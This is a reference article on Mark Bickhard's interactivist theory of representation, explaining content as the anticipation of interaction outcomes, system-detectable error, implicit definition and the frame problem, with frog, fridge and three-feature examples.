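# Interactivist representation: content as the anticipation of interaction outcomes

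## What a theory of representation has to explain

Interactivism is a theory of representation that the philosopher Mark Bickhard, of Lehigh University, has developed since the early 1970s. Its central claim is that a system represents its surroundings by anticipating how its own interactions with them would go. In an interaction, the system acts, the environment responds, and the response affects what the system does next. The anticipation is true of the surroundings if they would let the interaction go as anticipated, and false otherwise. Bickhard intends the claim to cover all representation, from a frog's readiness to catch a fly to human thought about numbers. He contrasts it with a much older family of views, on which a mental state represents a thing by corresponding to it in some way, as a copy corresponds to its original or a code sign to a letter.

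### Representation, content and error

A representation is a state or process of a system that is about something and can be true or false of it. Suppose a man on his way home believes that there is milk in his fridge. The belief is about the fridge, and its content is what must hold for the belief to be true, namely that the fridge has milk in it. If his flatmate finishes the milk, the belief's truth value changes from true to false, but its content stays the same. Bickhard (1993), in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, describes the content of a representation of a dog as whatever makes it represent a dog rather than something else or nothing. A theory of representation has to explain where content comes from in a way that lets a representation keep its content when it is false.

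An interactivist describes the man's belief as a readiness to open the door, lift the carton and pour. Bickhard writes in *Inter- and En- activism* (2016) that an agent has to select what to do next from what the situation allows. His example is that nobody can open the fridge for a beer in the middle of a forest. An indication that the fridge can be opened would be false there.

Error is the hard part because the most natural theories of content seem to rule it out. Many philosophers have held that a state represents whatever stands in some special relation to it, such as its cause or the condition with which it reliably varies. The man might glimpse a carton of buttermilk in bad light and take it for milk. If the special relation holds between his state and the buttermilk, the state correctly represents buttermilk. If the relation does not hold, the state represents nothing. As Bickhard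 explains in *Interactivism*, an introductory chapter on interactivist theory, a theory of this kind cannot account for the third possibility, that the representation exists and is false.

### Codes and borrowed content

The first of Bickhard's two starting complaints is about encodings, which are representations that stand in for others and borrow their content. In Morse code, three dots stand in for the letter S, which is useful because dots can travel down a telegraph wire and letters cannot. But the dots mean S only to people who already know the dots, the letter and the rule that pairs them. The code changes the form of a representation but adds no content. Bickhard uses this to argue against encodingism, his name for the view that all representation is encoding. One code can borrow its content from another, but the borrowing has to stop somewhere. A sign X at the lowest level has no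 other representation to borrow from, so we can say only that X stands in for X, which gives it no content. The codes that depend on X would then have no content to borrow, so if every representation were an encoding, nothing would represent anything.

Defenders of correspondence theories rely on relations that hold in nature whether or not anyone has agreed on them, not on a conventional code. Bickhard responds with the example of a detector in a mine that counts neutrinos from the sun. The count varies with the fusion in the sun as a matter of physics, but he argues that it encodes the fusion only for physicists who already know about neutrinos, fusion and the link between them. He adds that there are far too many such relations. When someone looks at a table, the resulting brain activity is causally linked to the retina, the light, the table's surface, the table a minute ago, the trees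 that supplied the wood and the sunlight that fed the trees. Defenders must explain which of these the activity represents.

This extension is easier to resist than the argument about Morse code. It assumes that a natural correspondence can give a state content only for someone who represents the correspondence. Defenders of the rival view will deny this, because they hold that the right relation makes the state a representation whether or not anybody knows of it. They still have to say which of the many relations is the right one. Bickhard acknowledges attempts to do this, but objects that they all take the standpoint of an observer who can see both the organism and its environment.

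### Errors that a system can detect for itself

Philosophers have also proposed solutions to the problem of error. Jerry Fodor, who grounded content in lawful relations between mental states and things, argued that mistaken cases depend on correct ones, but not the reverse. On a dark night a horse may trigger someone's cow representation, but only because cows trigger it, whereas cows would trigger it even if no horse ever did. Bickhard replies with the example of a poison that mimics a neurotransmitter. The poison can dock at a receptor in a nerve cell only because the neurotransmitter can, so the same one-way dependence holds, yet nothing in the receptor represents anything.

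Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske instead explain content by a state's history. Millikan derives it from the functions for which evolution selected the state, and Dretske from the learning through which the organism came to use it. Bickhard dismisses a couple of decades of work on error as a failure in *Interactivism*, but he is more generous to historical theories in *The interactivist model* (2009). On Millikan's account, the past settles a state's content independently of what the organism now faces, and Bickhard sees no conceptual difficulty in a mismatch between the two. The basic problem of error is therefore most serious for theories like Fodor's, and he needs other arguments against Millikan and Dretske. One is that history makes no difference to how a thing works now. If a molecule-for-molecule double of a zoo lion popped into existence, the two lions would behave alike, but on Millikan's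 theory only the zoo lion's organs would have functions.

Bickhard's other argument against them is his second starting complaint, that a theory must allow for system-detectable error, meaning error in a system's representations that the system itself can detect, even if fallibly and only occasionally. Animals and people adjust their behaviour when it goes wrong, and they learn from their mistakes. A system that could never detect its own errors could do neither, so any theory that makes such detection impossible is false. Bickhard holds that the theories of Fodor, Millikan and Dretske all fail this test. No organism can find out the content of its own states by consulting its evolutionary history, or the facts about what horses would do if cows did not. Even if it could, it would then have to compare that content with the thing in front of it, which would require another representation of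 that thing.

An old sceptical argument holds that people cannot check their own representations, because they would have to step outside themselves to compare them with the world. Bickhard thinks learning shows that this argument is wrong, and that its mistake is in how it understands checking. If a representation anticipates how an interaction will go for the system, the system can detect internally that the interaction has gone differently. When the man in the kitchen tips the carton and nothing comes out, he discovers his error without having to view the fridge from outside his own interactions with it.

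The strength of this argument depends on what counts as detecting an error. Bickhard requires the system to have access to the content of the state that failed. A follower of Millikan could answer that a frog learns from a missed strike if the miss changes what it does next time, whatever determines the content of the state that produced the strike. If that is enough for learning, the fact that animals learn does not refute historical theories like Millikan's.

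Bickhard's 2009 article turns these complaints into five conditions on any theory of representation:

- The system can detect errors in its own representations.
- The content of a representation is available to the workings of the system.
- So is the thing represented, in a form that the system can compare with the content.
- The representation could not be what it is without its content, just as an arc of a circle could not be that arc without its relation to the circle's centre. If content had to come from outside, something would have to supply and interpret it, and the interpreter's own representations would need explaining in turn.
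- Representation can emerge from processes that are not themselves representational.

Bickhard derives the later conditions from the demand for detectable error, so anyone who thinks the frog's way of learning is enough can resist most of the list. A separate argument also supports the condition about emergence. Nothing represented anything some thirteen billion years ago, and some things do now, so representation must have arisen from something that was not representation. Bickhard uses the same point against Fodor's argument that basic concepts must be innate. He asks why learning could not produce new representations if evolution could.

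### The development of the theory

According to Bickhard's *Vita* (2016), the starting point of interactivism was his doctoral dissertation, *A Model of Developmental and Psychological Processes* (University of Chicago, 1973). The dissertation already treated knowing as an intrinsic characteristic of any living system. It modelled a system and its environment as two abstract machines, each of which takes the other's outputs as its inputs. Certain sequences of inputs move the system from its initial state to one of its final states. The environment generates those inputs, partly in response to what the system does, so the final state depends on what the environment is like. In that sense, the system can recognise situations as well as strings of inputs.

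Bickhard added truth and falsity to the theory later. Looking back in 2016, he wrote that an important addition came in 1980, when he recognized that indications of further possible interactions could be anticipations with truth values, and therefore representations. He published the book *Cognition, Convention, and Communication* also in 1980. A 1983 book with D. M. Richie moved the theory from abstract machines to dynamic systems, because abstract machine theory cannot capture essential properties of timing. In the 1990s he added an account of how norms, such as the difference between working well and working badly, arise in systems that must keep themselves going.

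Bickhard places the theory near earlier work by the American pragmatists, especially Charles Peirce and John Dewey, and by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who explained children's knowledge of objects through what they can do with them. He also takes from Piaget the argument that representations can't be copies of the world, because one would already have to know what the world is like to make the copy. The theory is also close to that of the psychologist James Gibson, who held that perception picks up the possibilities for action that the environment offers an animal. But Lundh (2025), in a *Book review* of Bickhard's latest work, points out that Gibson rejected mental representation altogether, while Bickhard keeps it and treats it as an activity.

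Bickhard and Terveen (1995) extended the criticism of encodings to computing. Their book, *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science*, attributes the failures of many research projects in both fields to the presupposition that all representation is encoding. In 2009 the philosophy journal *Synthese* devoted a special issue to interactivism, for which Bickhard wrote his long statement of the model. The preface to his most recent account, *The Whole Person* (2025), explains that the theory spread so widely because his early positions clashed with standard assumptions in psychology, linguistics and philosophy, so he had to abandon those positions or replace the assumptions. Lundh admires the book but complains that its roughly 500 pages contain little about sentience, the capacity for sensation and feeling.

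### Two questions about artificial systems

The 1993 paper applies the argument about codes to computers. The symbols in a program have content for the people who write and use it, because those people decide what the symbols stand for, but Bickhard denies that the symbols have any content for the program itself. He argues that attempts to build machines with genuine representation will fail as long as their builders treat representation as encoding, and he offers interactivism as a framework within which they might succeed.

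Since then engineers have built many systems that predict the effects of their own actions. In AI, an agent is a system that receives input from its surroundings and selects actions that affect what it receives next. A world model is a learned component that predicts what will happen if an agent takes a given action. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop in which its output triggers actions and the results return to it as text. A tool call is an output of such an agent that runs a program or service, such as a web search, and brings back a result.

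Predicting a result looks much like anticipating it. Whether the similarity is more than superficial depends on two tests, and a system could pass one and fail the other. The first is whether the system anticipates the outcomes of its own interactions in the sense that Bickhard's theory requires, or produces descriptions of outcomes that only its users can interpret. The second is whether a failed prediction is an error for the system itself, or only for the people who rely on it.

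## How an anticipated interaction can be true or false

An animal can usually do several things in a given situation and has to choose one. Bickhard traces representation to the way complex animals solve this problem. In his standard example, a frog has two flies and a worm within reach of its tongue while the shadow of a hawk passes overhead. The frog could strike at either fly, eat the worm or jump into the water. It can choose among these options only if it has internal states that keep track of them, and on the interactivist account, representation begins with those states.

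### Triggering and selecting

In a simpler case, a bacterium keeps swimming if it is heading towards more sugar and tumbles for a moment if it is heading towards less. Bickhard calls this triggering, because detecting the condition sets off the action directly. Nothing in the bacterium marks tumbling as available before it starts.

One process in the frog marks the interactions that are possible now, and another selects among them according to the frog's current state and goals. An interaction potentiality is an interaction that the present situation would allow, whether or not the frog carries it out. An indication is a functional state (a state identified by what it does in the system) that marks such an interaction as available, together with its outcomes. Indicating an interaction does not start it, so a frog that dives away from the hawk can still have an indication for each of the flies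 it leaves behind.

Bickhard puts the starting point of representation in slightly different places in different texts. In *Interactivism*, he places it in indications. In his 2009 article, he already finds a minimal form of representing in triggered activity, such as a bacterium's swimming on. Swimming on helps to keep the bacterium alive only in some surroundings, so it presupposes that the bacterium is in such surroundings, which may be false.

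This broader version counts many processes as representations. Sweating, for example, cools a person only if the air is dry enough for the sweat to evaporate, so someone who sweats in a steam room would be misrepresenting the air. Anyone who finds this implausible can keep to the narrower version, which requires an indication that is available for selection. Bickhard emphasises another advantage of the narrower version, which is that an indication can be false even if the animal never acts on it, whereas a triggered action can go wrong only if it happens.

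### Differentiation

To mark a strike as available at the right times, the frog must be somewhat sensitive to whether there is a fly in front of it. Bickhard explains this sensitivity by an earlier interaction, such as a visual scan. The course of the scan depends on both how the frog works and what it is looking at. The frog's internal state when the scan ends is the interaction outcome. Suppose only two outcomes are possible, A and B. If the scan ends in A, the frog is in an A-type environment, which just means the type of environment that yields A.

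Bickhard calls this differentiation. The frog has sorted its surroundings into one of two types, but it has not represented anything about them. Nothing in state A specifies what A-type environments have in common, except that they produce A. This also means that A is neither true nor false, since the frog cannot be wrong that its surroundings produced A.

In the limiting case, a system can differentiate without any outputs, just by processing what comes in through the senses. Bickhard thinks perception is rarely so passive. People turn their heads to see what is behind some leaves, or push the branches aside. He counts reading an X-ray and running a chemical test as perception too, since people do these things mainly to find out what kind of situation they are in.

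### Setting up an indication

State A matters because of what it allows the frog to do next. Evolution or learning has shaped the frog so that entering A sets up an indication that it can flick its tongue in a certain direction and eat.

This step would make the account circular if the frog had to represent the strike and its result in order to indicate them, because the theory would then explain representation by representation. In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard avoids this by borrowing the idea of a pointer from computer programming. A pointer is a stored address that leads a program to another part of itself. A frog could have one subsystem that runs tongue strikes and another that runs dives, and a set of pointers to these subsystems would mark the interactions as available without describing them. The pointers pick out types of interaction, since the details of a particular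 strike will depend on features of the surroundings that the frog has not yet detected.

Outcomes need more care. The capture of a fly is an event in the world, and the frog would have to represent it in order to anticipate it as such. But a successful strike also leaves the frog in a certain internal state, and a pointer can lead to that state just as it can lead to a subsystem. This is why interactivists define outcomes as internal. Bickhard then describes how the rest could work without any prior representation:

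1. Pointers pick out possible internal states of the system.
2. Further pointers connect those states to the interactions that might produce them.
3. The system selects an interaction on the basis of the states connected to it.
4. When the interaction has run, the system either has entered an indicated state or has not.
5. Either result is a fact about the system's own condition, and it can influence what the system does next.

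Bickhard uses pointers to show that indication need not be circular. He does not claim that frogs' brains contain them, and he notes that there are other ways to model the same function.

Suppose the hawk has gone and the frog selects a strike at the nearer fly. During the strike, the frog is prepared for its internal processes to stay within a certain range, in which the tongue meets something and the frog swallows. If the processes stay within this range, the anticipation holds. If the tongue meets nothing, they leave it. Bickhard says that the anticipation is then false and also falsified "for the organism itself", because the discrepancy occurs in the frog's own processes.

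### The truth condition

Some notation helps to make the condition exact. Let i be a type of interaction and O the set of internal outcomes indicated for it. Let E(i, O) be the set of all environments in which i, if the system carried it out, would end in one of the outcomes in O. The truth condition is then:

An indication of i with O, in an environment e, is true if and only if e belongs to E(i, O).

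Because the definition of E(i, O) uses the word "would", an indication can be true even if the frog never acts on it. Suppose the frog has an indication for each fly and strikes at the one on the left. Its indication for the fly on the right was also true if a strike there would have succeeded. If the hawk's shadow sends the frog into the pond instead, both indications may still have been true. Bickhard, in *Interactive Knowing*, calls this point crucial because representations of more complex things consist largely of indications that the organism is not acting on.

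An environment here includes how it would respond. If a fly would dodge the frog's tongue, the indication is false, even if the fly is in exactly the right place when the frog sets up the indication.

Trying an interaction can reveal that an indication is false. If the frog strikes in e and ends in an outcome outside O, then e does not belong to E(i, O). The frog does not have to work this out, because it has ended in a state other than those it was prepared for, and that difference can affect what it does next. The check is fallible, because a cramp in the tongue could spoil a strike that the situation would have allowed. According to Bickhard, a failure shows that at least one of the interaction's presuppositions was false, but not which one.

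A functional presupposition is an unstated condition that must hold for an activity to go as indicated. Bickhard introduces the idea with conditions inside the body. Blood cannot circulate unless something pumps it, so circulation functionally presupposes that the heart is pumping. A frog's strike presupposes conditions outside the body, such as something edible within reach and no pane of glass in the way. In *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, Bickhard identifies the content of an indication with the presupposed conditions that concern the environment. The content of the frog's indication is therefore that its surroundings support the strike.

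This kind of content is implicit. The frog has no list of the conditions, and nobody could complete one, because there is always another way for a strike to fail. Bickhard suspects that trying to spell out such content causes the frame problem in AI, the difficulty of stating everything that is relevant to the effects of an action. Together, i and O determine which environments belong to E(i, O) without describing any of them, much as a set of axioms determines which structures satisfy it.

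In some passages, Bickhard requires only that the interaction reach an indicated outcome for the indication to be true. In others, including the one on content in *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, he requires that the interaction be appropriate, meaning roughly that it is likely to help keep the organism going. An interaction can meet the first requirement and fail the second. Suppose the frog swallows a pebble, and O contains the state the frog is in just after swallowing something. The strike has reached an indicated outcome, so the indication was true by the formula, but the strike was not appropriate, because the pebble does not feed the frog. The two requirements give the same result here only if O is limited to states that real food produces, such as no longer being hungry. What the frog represents therefore depends on which outcomes its selection process actually uses. A zoologist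 would have to study how the frog works to find this out, since knowing what tongues are for is not enough. Even with the right O, a strike might succeed by luck, which raises a separate difficulty about truth.

### Contact and content

Bickhard distinguishes contact, which is whatever an earlier interaction was in fact with, from content, which is what a later interaction presupposes about the situation. When light from a fly causes the frog's scan to end in A, the frog has made contact with the fly. The frog needs contact to set up its indications at suitable moments, but on Bickhard's view it does not represent something just because that thing caused a detection. Many theories would instead conclude that A represents the fly, or at least a small dark moving thing.

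The A-type environments, E(s, {A}), are those in which the frog's scan, s, ends in state A. A sets up an indication that a strike, i, would end in one of a set of outcomes, O. This serves the frog well to the extent that environments in E(s, {A}) also belong to E(i, O), the environments in which the strike does end in one of those outcomes. Around a pond they mostly do, because most things that look like flies to a frog are edible. But a pebble might also cause the scan to end in A. If O contains only states that follow a meal, the frog's environment then belongs to E(s, {A}) but not to E(i, O), and the indication is false. The error is in the indication rather than in A, which has no content and so has not misrepresented the pebble as a fly.

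In a note to his 2009 article, Bickhard makes a similar point without the notation. The outcomes of a differentiating interaction divide all possible environments into classes. An indication that a situation in one class also belongs to another has a truth value, but the classes themselves do not.

A-type environments usually contain flies, and the frog's survival depends on this fact, but the frog does not need to represent it. Bickhard thinks that standard theories credit the frog with knowledge that only an outside observer has. He makes the same criticism of textbooks that describe nerve cells as encoding lines or the frequencies of sounds. Activity in these cells differentiates lines and frequencies, and the animal can use that activity to set up indications, but the activity does not represent what it differentiates.

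The distinction also lets Bickhard set aside the problem of too many correspondences. For an interactivist, state A represents none of the things that correspond to it, so Bickhard does not have to explain which of them it represents.

The case against Dretske is less clear, because his theory also refers to the conditions for successful action. Bickhard quotes Dretske as saying that an internal state C comes to cause a behaviour M "because of what it indicates about F", where F is the set of conditions on which M's success depends. By "indicates", Dretske means roughly "is correlated with". Bickhard objects that this "because" cannot describe a cause, since the frog has no access to the correlation between C and F, and so the correlation cannot affect anything inside the frog.

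Dretske can reasonably reply that if C regularly occurs when F holds, then acting on C regularly succeeds, and each success can strengthen the link between C and M. The correlation then affects the frog through its results, although the frog never represents the correlation. Bickhard needs something similar, since his frog also has to come to set up strikes after A and not after B. They still disagree about where content comes from. For Dretske, C has content because of what it was correlated with during learning, whereas Bickhard gives content to the indication because of what the strike requires now.

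A drawback of Bickhard's answer is that the frog does not represent flies as flies. The same indication would be true of a beetle that the frog could catch and swallow in the same way. This may be the right result for frogs, but people can think of a fly as a six-legged insect without intending to do anything with it, so the theory needs something richer than a single indication.

### Situation knowledge

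The additional resources come from the ways indications can combine. They can branch, as when the frog has indications for two flies and a worm at once. They are also conditional, in that the frog sets up an indication of a strike if its scan ends in A, and it remains ready to do so when no fly is around and no such indication is active. Bickhard stresses that this readiness is a present fact about how the frog works, even though it concerns something not happening.

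Indications can form chains, because carrying out one interaction may create the conditions for another. Bickhard gives the example of getting a drink from the refrigerator, which requires opening the door first. Let x be opening the door and y taking a drink, with outcome sets P and Q. The chained indication, that opening the door will make a drink available, is true if opening the door would end in P and would leave the person in an environment that belongs to E(y, Q). If there is nothing to drink inside, the indication for the door is true but the chained one is false, which the person can discover only by opening the door.

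In a sufficiently complex animal, branching and chained conditionals form a large web. Bickhard calls it the animal's situation knowledge, meaning its knowledge of what the present situation makes possible. The animal has to update the web constantly, because its own actions, events around it and the passage of time all change what it can do next. Bickhard calls this updating apperception. On this view, the main purpose of perceiving is to keep the web up to date.

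Webs also allow an animal to represent something it cannot currently perceive. If a frog can link its indications, it may still represent a fly that has gone behind a leaf as something it could reach by first moving round the leaf. Bickhard says that this linking requires enough capacity for learning and memory, so not every animal that has indications will have much of a web. He uses webs to explain how a child represents a toy block, and he adds a second level of interaction to explain how people represent numbers. The theory is ambitious mainly because of these extensions, and the frog example provides no evidence for them.

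### How the model is meant to satisfy Bickhard's five conditions

Bickhard claims that even the minimal version of the model meets all five of his conditions on a theory of representation, but this claim is more secure for some conditions than for others.

System-detectable error is the most straightforward condition. A failed strike leaves the frog in a state outside O, and the frog's own processes can respond to that. The condition requires only that the frog be able to detect error. The frog will never check most of its indications, and Bickhard allows that some species cannot make full use of their failures.

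According to Bickhard, the content is accessible to the frog because its preparedness for a certain course of events is one of its own states. But he also identifies content with the conditions that the strike presupposes, which are out in the pond. The frog has no more direct access to the absence of a pane of glass than to its own evolutionary history. Bickhard can reply that the frog doesn't need direct access to the conditions, since it registers their failure through the outcome of the strike, but a follower of Millikan could say the same. The two theories still differ, though less than Bickhard's criticism of Millikan suggests. In his model, the preparedness that the outcome violates also determines the content, whereas in hers the content depends on a history that plays no part in comparing the outcome with what the frog was prepared for.

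The sceptic thinks it is impossible to compare the content with the thing represented. Bickhard replies that the frog anticipates a range of its own possible futures, so it can check the result "functionally, not epistemically", by either entering one of the indicated states or failing to. This answers the sceptic's argument, but it raises the question of why the frog represents the pond at all, and not merely its own future states. Interactivists answer that O and i together pick out a set of environments, E(i, O). The theory's claim to explain how representations are about the world depends on this step from future states to environments.

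The content must also be essential to the representation. Nobody has to assign E(i, O) to the frog's indication from outside. Bickhard argues that no system of this kind could engage in the interaction without presupposing the same supporting conditions. This holds only if i includes the body that carries out the interaction, because the same pattern of nerve signals would succeed in fewer places in a frog with a shorter tongue.

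Representation emerges when the model's pointers and internal states, which represent nothing on their own, form a system that selects and carries out interactions. That system's activity presupposes things about the environment, and these presuppositions can be true or false. Bickhard acknowledges that this depends on "indication" and "anticipation" already being normative notions, because an outcome outside O must count as something going wrong, not just as a different outcome. He derives that norm, in a separate argument, from the way living systems keep themselves in existence.

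### Three functional conditions for anticipation

Much of the account holds without that argument, because one can check whether a system anticipates outcomes without deciding whether a mismatch is an error for the system. The three conditions below are this reference's summary of what the system must have, and Bickhard does not give them in this form.

1. The system has a state that is specific to the outcome of an action it could take. The state must vary both with the action and with the outcome, so a general expectation about what will happen next is not enough. The frog has such a state for each fly before it strikes. The bacterium, as Bickhard describes it, has no such state for tumbling.
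2. The system uses that state in selecting what to do. If removing the state would never change which action the system selected, the state might still be useful to an observer who wanted to predict the outcome, but it would not be an indication for the system.
3. A mismatch between the state and the actual outcome changes the system's later processing. After a miss, the frog might adjust its aim, turn to the worm or become less ready to strike at things of that kind. If every miss left its later processing exactly as a hit would have done, the frog would not meet this condition.

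## How content is fixed by implicit definition

Nothing in the frog describes the environments in which its indication would be true. Interactivists use implicit definition to explain how the indication can still have definite truth conditions. Mathematicians often specify their subject this way, by stating a few axioms and then considering everything that satisfies them. Bickhard extends this method from axioms to the internal states in which interactions end.

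### Axioms and their models

An explicit definition supplies a phrase that can replace the term it defines. "Bachelor" means "unmarried man", so anyone can swap one for the other. An implicit definition supplies no such phrase. Consider three axioms about things called points and lines:

- There are exactly three points.
- Every line contains exactly two points.
- Any two points lie together on exactly one line.

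The corners and sides of a triangle satisfy these axioms. So do three tennis players and the three matches between them, one for each pair, with players as points and matches as lines. The axioms determine whether any given structure satisfies them, though they contain no terms specific to triangles or tennis. Logicians call the structures that satisfy a set of axioms its models.

David Hilbert made the method famous with his axioms for geometry, published in 1899. He left "point", "line" and "between" undefined and used the axioms to fix only how they relate to one another. His axiom of parallels is that, through a point outside a given line, there is at most one line in the same plane that never meets the given line. Without this axiom, the others hold both in the ordinary flat plane and in the hyperbolic plane, where many such lines pass through the point. Adding it rules out the hyperbolic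 plane.

Gottlob Frege objected that a definition of "point" should settle whether his pocket watch is a point, and that Hilbert's axioms do not. Kuyumcuoğlu Tütüncüoğlu's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Implicit Definition as Unifying Logic of Mental Representation*, discusses this dispute alongside a later criticism by Gottfried Gabriel, who argued that Hilbert's axioms define a type of structure and not the individual terms. Interactivists can accept Gabriel's correction because they need implicit definition only to define a class of environments.

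### An example with three features

In his 1993 paper, Bickhard holds that a possible final state of an interaction implicitly defines the class of environments that would lead the system to that state, as a set of axioms implicitly defines the class of its models.

Suppose environments differ in only three features, each of which is on or off. In environment 110, for instance, features 1 and 2 are on and feature 3 is off. A system probes feature 1, then probes feature 2 if feature 1 was on, or feature 3 if feature 1 was off. It ends in state A if the last reading was on, and in state B if the last reading was off. Probing does not change the features.

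| Environment | First reading | Second reading | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | feature 1 off | feature 3 off | B |
| 001 | feature 1 off | feature 3 on | A |
| 010 | feature 1 off | feature 3 off | B |
| 011 | feature 1 off | feature 3 on | A |
| 100 | feature 1 on | feature 2 off | B |
| 101 | feature 1 on | feature 2 off | B |
| 110 | feature 1 on | feature 2 on | A |
| 111 | feature 1 on | feature 2 on | A |

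State A implicitly defines the class containing 110, 111, 001 and 011. The system has a procedure that ends in A in each of these environments, but no list of them. It does not record which feature it probed second, so it ends in the same state in 110 as in 001. The four environments share no feature setting.

An observer who knows about the features can describe the class explicitly: either features 1 and 2 are on, or feature 1 is off and feature 3 is on. This description picks out the same four environments as the probing procedure, but only the procedure is part of the system. A result in logic called Beth's theorem may still seem to make implicit definition redundant. Roughly, it shows that in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", any theory that implicitly defines a term also yields an explicit definition of it. Bickhard replies in his 2009 article that the theorem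 does not hold for every kind of logic and model, and that where it does hold, the two definitions need only pick out the same things, as they do in this example.

### Where the content lies

The class that A implicitly defines is not A's content. In both texts, Bickhard treats ending in A as mere differentiation, like the end of the frog's scan. Implicit definition of this kind is also very common. A lock, for example, implicitly defines the class of keys that would open it, but nobody thinks it represents them.

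Content arises when A sets up an indication. Suppose the system is then ready to pull a lever and end in state F, and that pulling the lever ends in F if and only if feature 2 is on. F also implicitly defines the class of environments in which pulling the lever would end in F, namely 010, 011, 110 and 111. The content of the indication is that the present environment belongs to this class. This is true in 110, 111 and 011, but false in 001, where the system has entered A although feature 2 is off.

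In 1993, Bickhard treats the indication as a general claim, which here would be that the lever works in A-type environments. A single failure makes this claim false, even while the system is in 110. In 2009, he treats the claim as one about "this" environment, which makes it true in 110. The later version is better suited to judging a particular anticipation, since a frog can be right about one fly even if its scans sometimes mislead it. The general claim is more useful for describing what learning should correct, the link between A and the lever.

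The 2009 article also describes the content of an indication as what the interaction functionally presupposes. This is the same content, because an environment meets every presupposition of pulling the lever and ending in F exactly when it belongs to the class that F defines. The term "implicit definition" now appears mainly in an argument about David Hume. On the standard reading, Hume argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises about what is, because one can use definitions to replace any new term in the conclusion with terms from the premises. Bickhard answers that one cannot do this with implicitly defined terms. If he is right, he has removed an obstacle to explaining norms in natural terms, but he still has to provide the explanation.

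Kuyumcuoğlu Tütüncüoğlu makes implicit definition the core of the theory and sometimes writes as if it were enough for content. She says that representations define their contents much as axioms define their terms, so flies and black pebbles may both satisfy a frog's representation of food. On its own, this would make the content the class of things that the frog's scan differentiates. But she also requires anticipations that can fail, which brings her view into agreement with Bickhard's.

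She considers the objection that the comparison with axioms is a category mistake, because defining is a logical operation whereas a representation exists in an organism. She answers that fixing a class is one aspect of what a representation is, and that it plays the role that correspondence plays in rival theories. She compares an organism's fit with its surroundings to the fit between a ship's hull and the sea, which need not share a form. This answer is reasonable but incomplete. A hull suits some waters and not others without representing any of them, so the comparison shows how a class can be fixed but not how a representation can be about that class.

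### How the class can change

Kuyumcuoğlu Tütüncüoğlu prefers implicit definition mainly because it helps explain learning. An implicitly defined class changes when the system's procedure changes, so practice can gradually make the representation more precise. This would be hard to explain if the representation were a copy or a code with fixed content.

In the example, the lever fails in 001. The system might respond by also probing feature 2 whenever it reads feature 3 as on, and then ending in A only if feature 2 is on too. A's class then shrinks to 110, 111 and 011, and the lever works in all of them. Kuyumcuoğlu Tütüncüoğlu likens this kind of refinement to adding an axiom. The comparison is imperfect because a new procedure might let in environments that used to lead to B, whereas a new axiom can never let in models that the old axioms excluded.

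Success can also hide that a class is narrower than it needs to be. In one of her examples, a hotel guest has to scan his key card before the lift will take him to his room. He also scans it for the public floors, although the lift would take him there without it. Every trip succeeds, so his anticipation is true each time, but he never discovers that the scan is unnecessary for the public floors. He could find out by pressing the buttons in every combination, with and without the card, but most situations allow too many variations for anyone to try them all.

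### Unbounded content and the frame problem

An observer can list every environment in the three-feature world. If the environments had a fourth feature that the system never probed, A's class would grow from four members to eight. With *n* features, it would have 2ⁿ⁻¹ members. Real surroundings have no fixed list of features, so no such total can be calculated. The class still excludes the half of possible environments that lead to B, however many features there are. Content is unbounded in the sense that pulling a real lever, like the frog's strike, presupposes more than anyone could list.

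Bickhard argues in *Why Children Don’t have to Solve the Frame Problems* that trying to make such content explicit produces the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised this problem in 1969 for programs that use logic to work out the effects of actions. In such a program, a statement that painting a block changes its colour implies nothing about the block's position. The programmer must add that painting a block does not move it, and must do the same for every other action and every fact that the action leaves unchanged. A hundred actions and a hundred facts could require nearly ten thousand statements. Philosophers later used the name for the wider problem of how a system can pick out the knowledge relevant to what it is doing without checking everything it knows.

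Bickhard starts from the premise that an encoding must have explicit content, because an encoding without it would encode nothing. Yet people take an unbounded number of things for granted. Someone pouring milk assumes that nobody has glued the carton to the shelf or filled it with cement. If each assumption needed its own encoding, nobody could learn or store them all. The readiness to lift and pour presupposes them all at once, so the person need not represent any of them separately.

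A defender of encodings can reply that people store a few general beliefs and infer the rest as needed. That solves the storage problem, but the person still has to know which inferences are worth drawing, which is the wider frame problem. Bickhard's account does better because the person doesn't have to infer anything about glue before reaching for the carton. If the carton is stuck, the person will find out by trying to lift it.

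His account has less of an advantage when the situation changes. Suppose the man in the kitchen hears his flatmate unplug the fridge. He should no longer expect the light to come on when he opens the door, but he can still expect water from the tap. Something must determine which parts of his situation knowledge to update, and this is close to the problem McCarthy and Hayes started with. Bickhard gives part of an answer in the 1993 paper, where he suggests that an established pattern of possible interactions should remain available until the system has an indication that something has destroyed it. This saves the man from reconsidering the tap, but it does not explain how he recognises what the loss of power affects.

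Fodor illustrated the difficulty by jokingly defining a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. Switching on the fridge turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, and a system that tried to keep track of such changes would never finish. An interactivist can say that a frog ignores fridgeons because none of its interactions would turn out differently if particles became fridgeons. But people understand the definition as soon as they hear it and still ignore fridgeons, so they need a different explanation.

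Implicit content is one of several proposed remedies for the frame problem. *Interactively converging on context-sensitive representations* keeps internal representations of the world but makes them depend on context, building them as needed from working memory, long-term memory and current input. It assumes that the frame problem arises from the use of representations, but that higher cognition cannot do without them. The frame problem is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that people rely on a fixed stock of explicit statements than to accept interactivism in particular.

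### Unintended models

Axioms often have models that nobody intended. For example, the usual first-order axioms for arithmetic are true of the ordinary numbers and also of structures with extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. If an indication fixes its content the way axioms fix their models, it may also be true in environments it was never meant to cover.

Bickhard replied in 2009 that this is mainly a problem for number systems, where mathematicians want the axioms to describe a single structure. It is not a problem for the definition of a group, a set with an operation that obeys a few simple laws, because that definition is useful precisely for covering many very different groups. Bickhard makes this reply while discussing Hume, but it also works for content. The lever's indication has no single intended environment, so being true in several is not a defect.

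The objection is harder to meet if it concerns the class as a whole. A's class is disjunctive: some members qualify because features 1 and 2 are on, others because feature 1 is off and feature 3 is on. This is not a problem for A, which has no content, but the class that an indication is about can be just as untidy. An interactivist can reply that the class looks untidy only in the observer's terms, since all its members are environments in which the interaction would succeed, and that for many animals no finer distinction may matter. A person who thinks of something as a fly would anticipate much more, such as what a magnifying glass would reveal. Each further anticipation rules out more environments, as each further axiom rules out more models, but it is doubtful that any finite number of anticipations would leave only flies.

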